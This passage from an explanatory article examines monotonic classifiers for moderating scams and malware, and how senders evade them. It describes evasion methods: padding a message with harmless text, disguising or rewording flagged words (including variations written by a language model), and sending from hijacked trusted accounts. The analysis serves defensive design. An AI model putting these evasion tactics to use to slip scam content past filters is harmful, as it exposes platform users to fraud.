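This guarantee would also be difficult to impose on a language model. For MalSets, it requires the network to process each feature separately. A language model's representation of a word depends on the words around it, so added text can change how the model represents the harmful part. Taking the highest score over all the words would reduce dilution, but the score could still fall.

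These studies of monotonic classifiers tested programs, emails and ordinary photographs, so they don't show how often the rule would cause false positives on a social network. The email results may underestimate that rate, because legitimate emails seldom reproduce an entire spam message, whereas people on social networks often quote posts they object to.

A moderator could still use context that the sender can't easily fake. Incer and colleagues did this by treating the absence of a trusted signature as a suspicious feature. In the four-word example, the feature could be "not sent from a known school account", with a weight of 2. If the threshold is 4.5, the school's notice about the baking contest scores 3.69 and passes. The padded scam from an unknown account scores 5.69 and is blocked, and no added words can lower its score. But a scam sent from a hijacked school account would get through,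 and the school's notice would be blocked if a parent forwarded it.

An operator could also use a monotonic classifier to choose posts for human review instead of removing them automatically. A false positive would then take up a moderator's time, and the moderator could read the whole post. This would work only if the classifier flagged few enough posts for moderators to read.

### Removing or rewording the harmful part

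A sender can lower a monotonic classifier's score by removing evidence of harm. Disguising the words "claim" and "prize" lowers it just as much as it would lower an ordinary classifier's score. Fleshman and colleagues argue that blocking the easy attack, adding harmless content, is still worthwhile because it forces the attacker to use a harder one.

That argument is stronger for malware than for text. A program that encrypts a victim's files has to open and change them, so its author can't remove every trace of that behavior without breaking the program. But a scammer can word the same prize offer in many different ways, and a language model can now write the variations, as one did in Jian and colleagues' rewriting experiment.

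Some disguises leave traces, such as the invisible characters in the loan campaign that Microsoft detected. A monotonic classifier can count these traces as evidence of harm, and if they raise the score, adding a paragraph about school can't lower it. A scam reworded in ordinary language leaves no such traces.
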